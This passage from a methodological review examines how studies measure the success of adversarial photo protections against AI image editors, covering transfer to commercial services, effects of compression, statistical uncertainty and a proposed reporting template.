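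On InstructPix2Pix, all ten protections scored between 79% and 91% on the new instructions. SIFM scored 85%, compared with 68% in the paper that introduced it. Such a narrow range of high scores would be expected if the editor failed on many of the requests even without protection.

The attacker's success rate also depends on the kind of request. *VETO* divides its benchmark equally among harmless edits, defamatory edits and graphic violence. With FLUX.2 as the editor, the attacker succeeded in 54% of harmless edits on photos protected by DeContext and 91% on unprotected photos, a relative rate of 59%. For defamatory edits, the rates were 17% and 75%, a relative rate of 23%. *VETO* suggests that defamatory edits are easier to disrupt because they depend on keeping the person's identity. A protection tested only on harmless requests could therefore look less effective than it would be against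 defamation. An average over all requests depends on the benchmark's mix, and *VETO* states that its equal split is not an estimate of what attackers ask for.

An owner would also like to know how many photos resist every request. An average ISR of 65% over five instructions doesn't show this, because the share of photos on which all five edits fail could be anywhere from 0% to 65%. It would be about 12% if the outcomes were independent. Both groups have the verdicts to calculate this share but publish only the average.

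### Editors the owner did not plan for

Dong and colleagues measured how well a perturbation carries over to another editor by computing it on one model and testing it on a second. SIFM perturbations made for InstructPix2Pix had an ISR of 49% on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 79% for perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 3 itself. Those made for Stable Diffusion 3 had an ISR of 62% on InstructPix2Pix, compared with 83% for those made for InstructPix2Pix. SIFM did better than the three other protections in both tests, by 7 and 10 points, but with only 100 photos, gaps of that size could be due to chance.

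These scores also count requests that the editor would have failed without any protection. On Stable Diffusion 3, PhotoGuard's diffusion version scored 31% in the same test, so the editor probably fails by itself on no more than about 31% of the requests, unless that perturbation helped the attacker. SIFM's 49% would then mean that it prevented at least a quarter of the edits that would otherwise have succeeded (1 − 51/69 = 26%). The evidence is weaker for InstructPix2Pix. The other three protections scored 50% to 52% on that editor, but EditShield scored only 48% even when its perturbations were made for it, so the editor's own failures could account for nearly all of the 50% to 52%.

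Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, designed an addition to existing protections, called TDAE, that is meant to make them work on unfamiliar editors. Instead of only maximising the distance L between the protected and clean edits, TDAE minimises

−L + λ · ‖∇L‖₂

where ∇L is the gradient of L and λ sets the weight of the second term. A small gradient means that L changes little when the perturbation changes slightly. The idea is that a perturbation in such a flat region should keep its effect when the editor changes slightly too. Every few steps, the program also adjusts the numerical form of the instruction until the edit works again, and then strengthens the perturbation against this new version.

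Zhang and colleagues report only distances from the clean edit, with no success rate. For perturbations transferred from InstructPix2Pix to Stable Diffusion 3, adding TDAE to Semantic Attack lowered PSNR from 20.98 to 19.64 and raised LPIPS from 0.349 to 0.366. Gu and colleagues measured a PSNR of 20.78 for random noise on Stable Diffusion 3, though with other photos. Since Semantic Attack alone scored close to that, the small gain in distance is very weak evidence that more edits failed.

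Nasery and colleagues later tested TDAE and other protections on three commercial editors: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. They computed the earlier protections on a small open editor from the FLUX.2 family. All methods, including their own, MIRAGE, had a perturbation budget of 16/255. BlurGuard, one of the protections in the table below, filters its perturbation to make it survive image processing.

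| Protection | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion version | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The MIRAGE row gives the share of requests that the service refused, while the other four rows give the share of edits that an AI judge considered failures. For 100 photos with varied instructions, an edit had to meet four conditions similar to those in *VETO*. For another 48 photos, all of people, the judge decided only whether the edited picture showed the same person.

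This uneven counting can't explain the gap and may understate MIRAGE's lead, since counting spoiled edits as well as refusals could only raise its score. The missing baseline matters more for the low figures. Nasery and colleagues don't report how many edits of unprotected photos the judge would reject, so the 2% to 14% for the earlier protections may consist entirely of ordinary editing mistakes. For refusals, another method provides a rough baseline. It altered photos by trial and error against OpenAI's public moderation tool and led to refusals in only 0% to 4.1% of cases. The services therefore rarely refuse such requests without a strong reason, and MIRAGE's perturbation almost certainly caused the refusals recorded for it.

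A rate measured on a commercial service can go out of date because the provider can change its model or filter without telling anyone. Nasery and colleagues reran all their final tests on 10 June 2026 for this reason, and noticed that their success rate against Grok changed considerably between early and mid-June. A photo may stay online for years, so its owner can't assume that a rate from a single day still applies.

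Perturbations carry over much better between closely related models. *VETO* computed perturbations on a compressed version of FLUX.2 and tested them on four relatives, including a faster version and a much smaller model. Edit success rates fell from 67–77% on unprotected photos to 1–6%. *VETO* also computed a single perturbation for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit together. With a budget of 12/255, edits succeeded 1.7% of the time on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO-Edit, compared with 81% and 58% for unprotected photos. This helps an owner who can guess which open editors an attacker might use, but it can't cover editors that only their developers can inspect.

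Social networks compress and resize uploads, which also lowers protection rates even when nobody is trying to remove the perturbation. Under a simulation of this processing, the relative success rate of edits against the strengthened version of *VETO* rose from 3% to 55%, and its lead over DeContext disappeared. The baseline was calculated from unprotected photos processed the same way, which is necessary because processing alone can spoil edits. MIRAGE held up better, with refusal rates of at least 73% on 48 photos. A rate measured only on unprocessed files therefore doesn't reflect the conditions that many published photos undergo.

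### How much of a rate is chance

Success rates from small tests are uncertain, and neither Dong and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues give confidence intervals for the ISR. An ISR of 79% on 100 photos has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 86%. *VETO* includes a test on 40 real photos, in which one edit succeeded against its own protection, three against EditShield and 30 with no protection. The 95% intervals for the two protections are roughly 0.4% to 13% and 3% to 20%, so the test can't show which is better, although both are clearly better than no protection.

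Several edits of one photo are not independent pieces of evidence, because a photo that resists one request may be more likely to resist the next. If a test uses m edits per photo and the outcomes for the same photo have a correlation of ρ, then N edits contain only as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five new instructions for each of 100 photos and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 edits are worth about 167. The margin of error for an ISR of 65% grows from about 4 points to about 7.

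Researchers can allow for this by resampling photos instead of edits. They draw a new set of photos at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keep all the edits of each photo together. They recalculate the rate for thousands of such sets and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for relative rates and for success within five attempts.

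### A template for reporting

The following items would let a reader compare a protection's success rate with another laboratory's.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The exact rule for a failed edit, including how it treats identity loss, unchanged photos, refusals and partial edits, with a separate rate for each kind of failure |
| Judge | The model and its version, the full prompt, the rule for combining verdicts, and agreement with people on a sample of the same outputs |
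| Unprotected baseline | The success rate on unprotected photos with the same instructions, judge and image processing, followed by the absolute and relative rates for protected photos |
| Seeds per image | At least five new seeds for each photo and instruction, with the success rate for one attempt and for any of five, for protected and unprotected photos |
| Unseen instructions | Results for requests that played no part in computing the perturbation, by kind of request, and the share of photos that resisted all of them |
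| Editors and dates | Which editors the perturbation was made for, which others it was tested on, and the test date for each commercial service |
| Budget and processing | The perturbation budget, how the researchers chose it, and the rate after ordinary compression and resizing |
| Intervals | The number of photos and edits, and 95% intervals from resampling whole photos |
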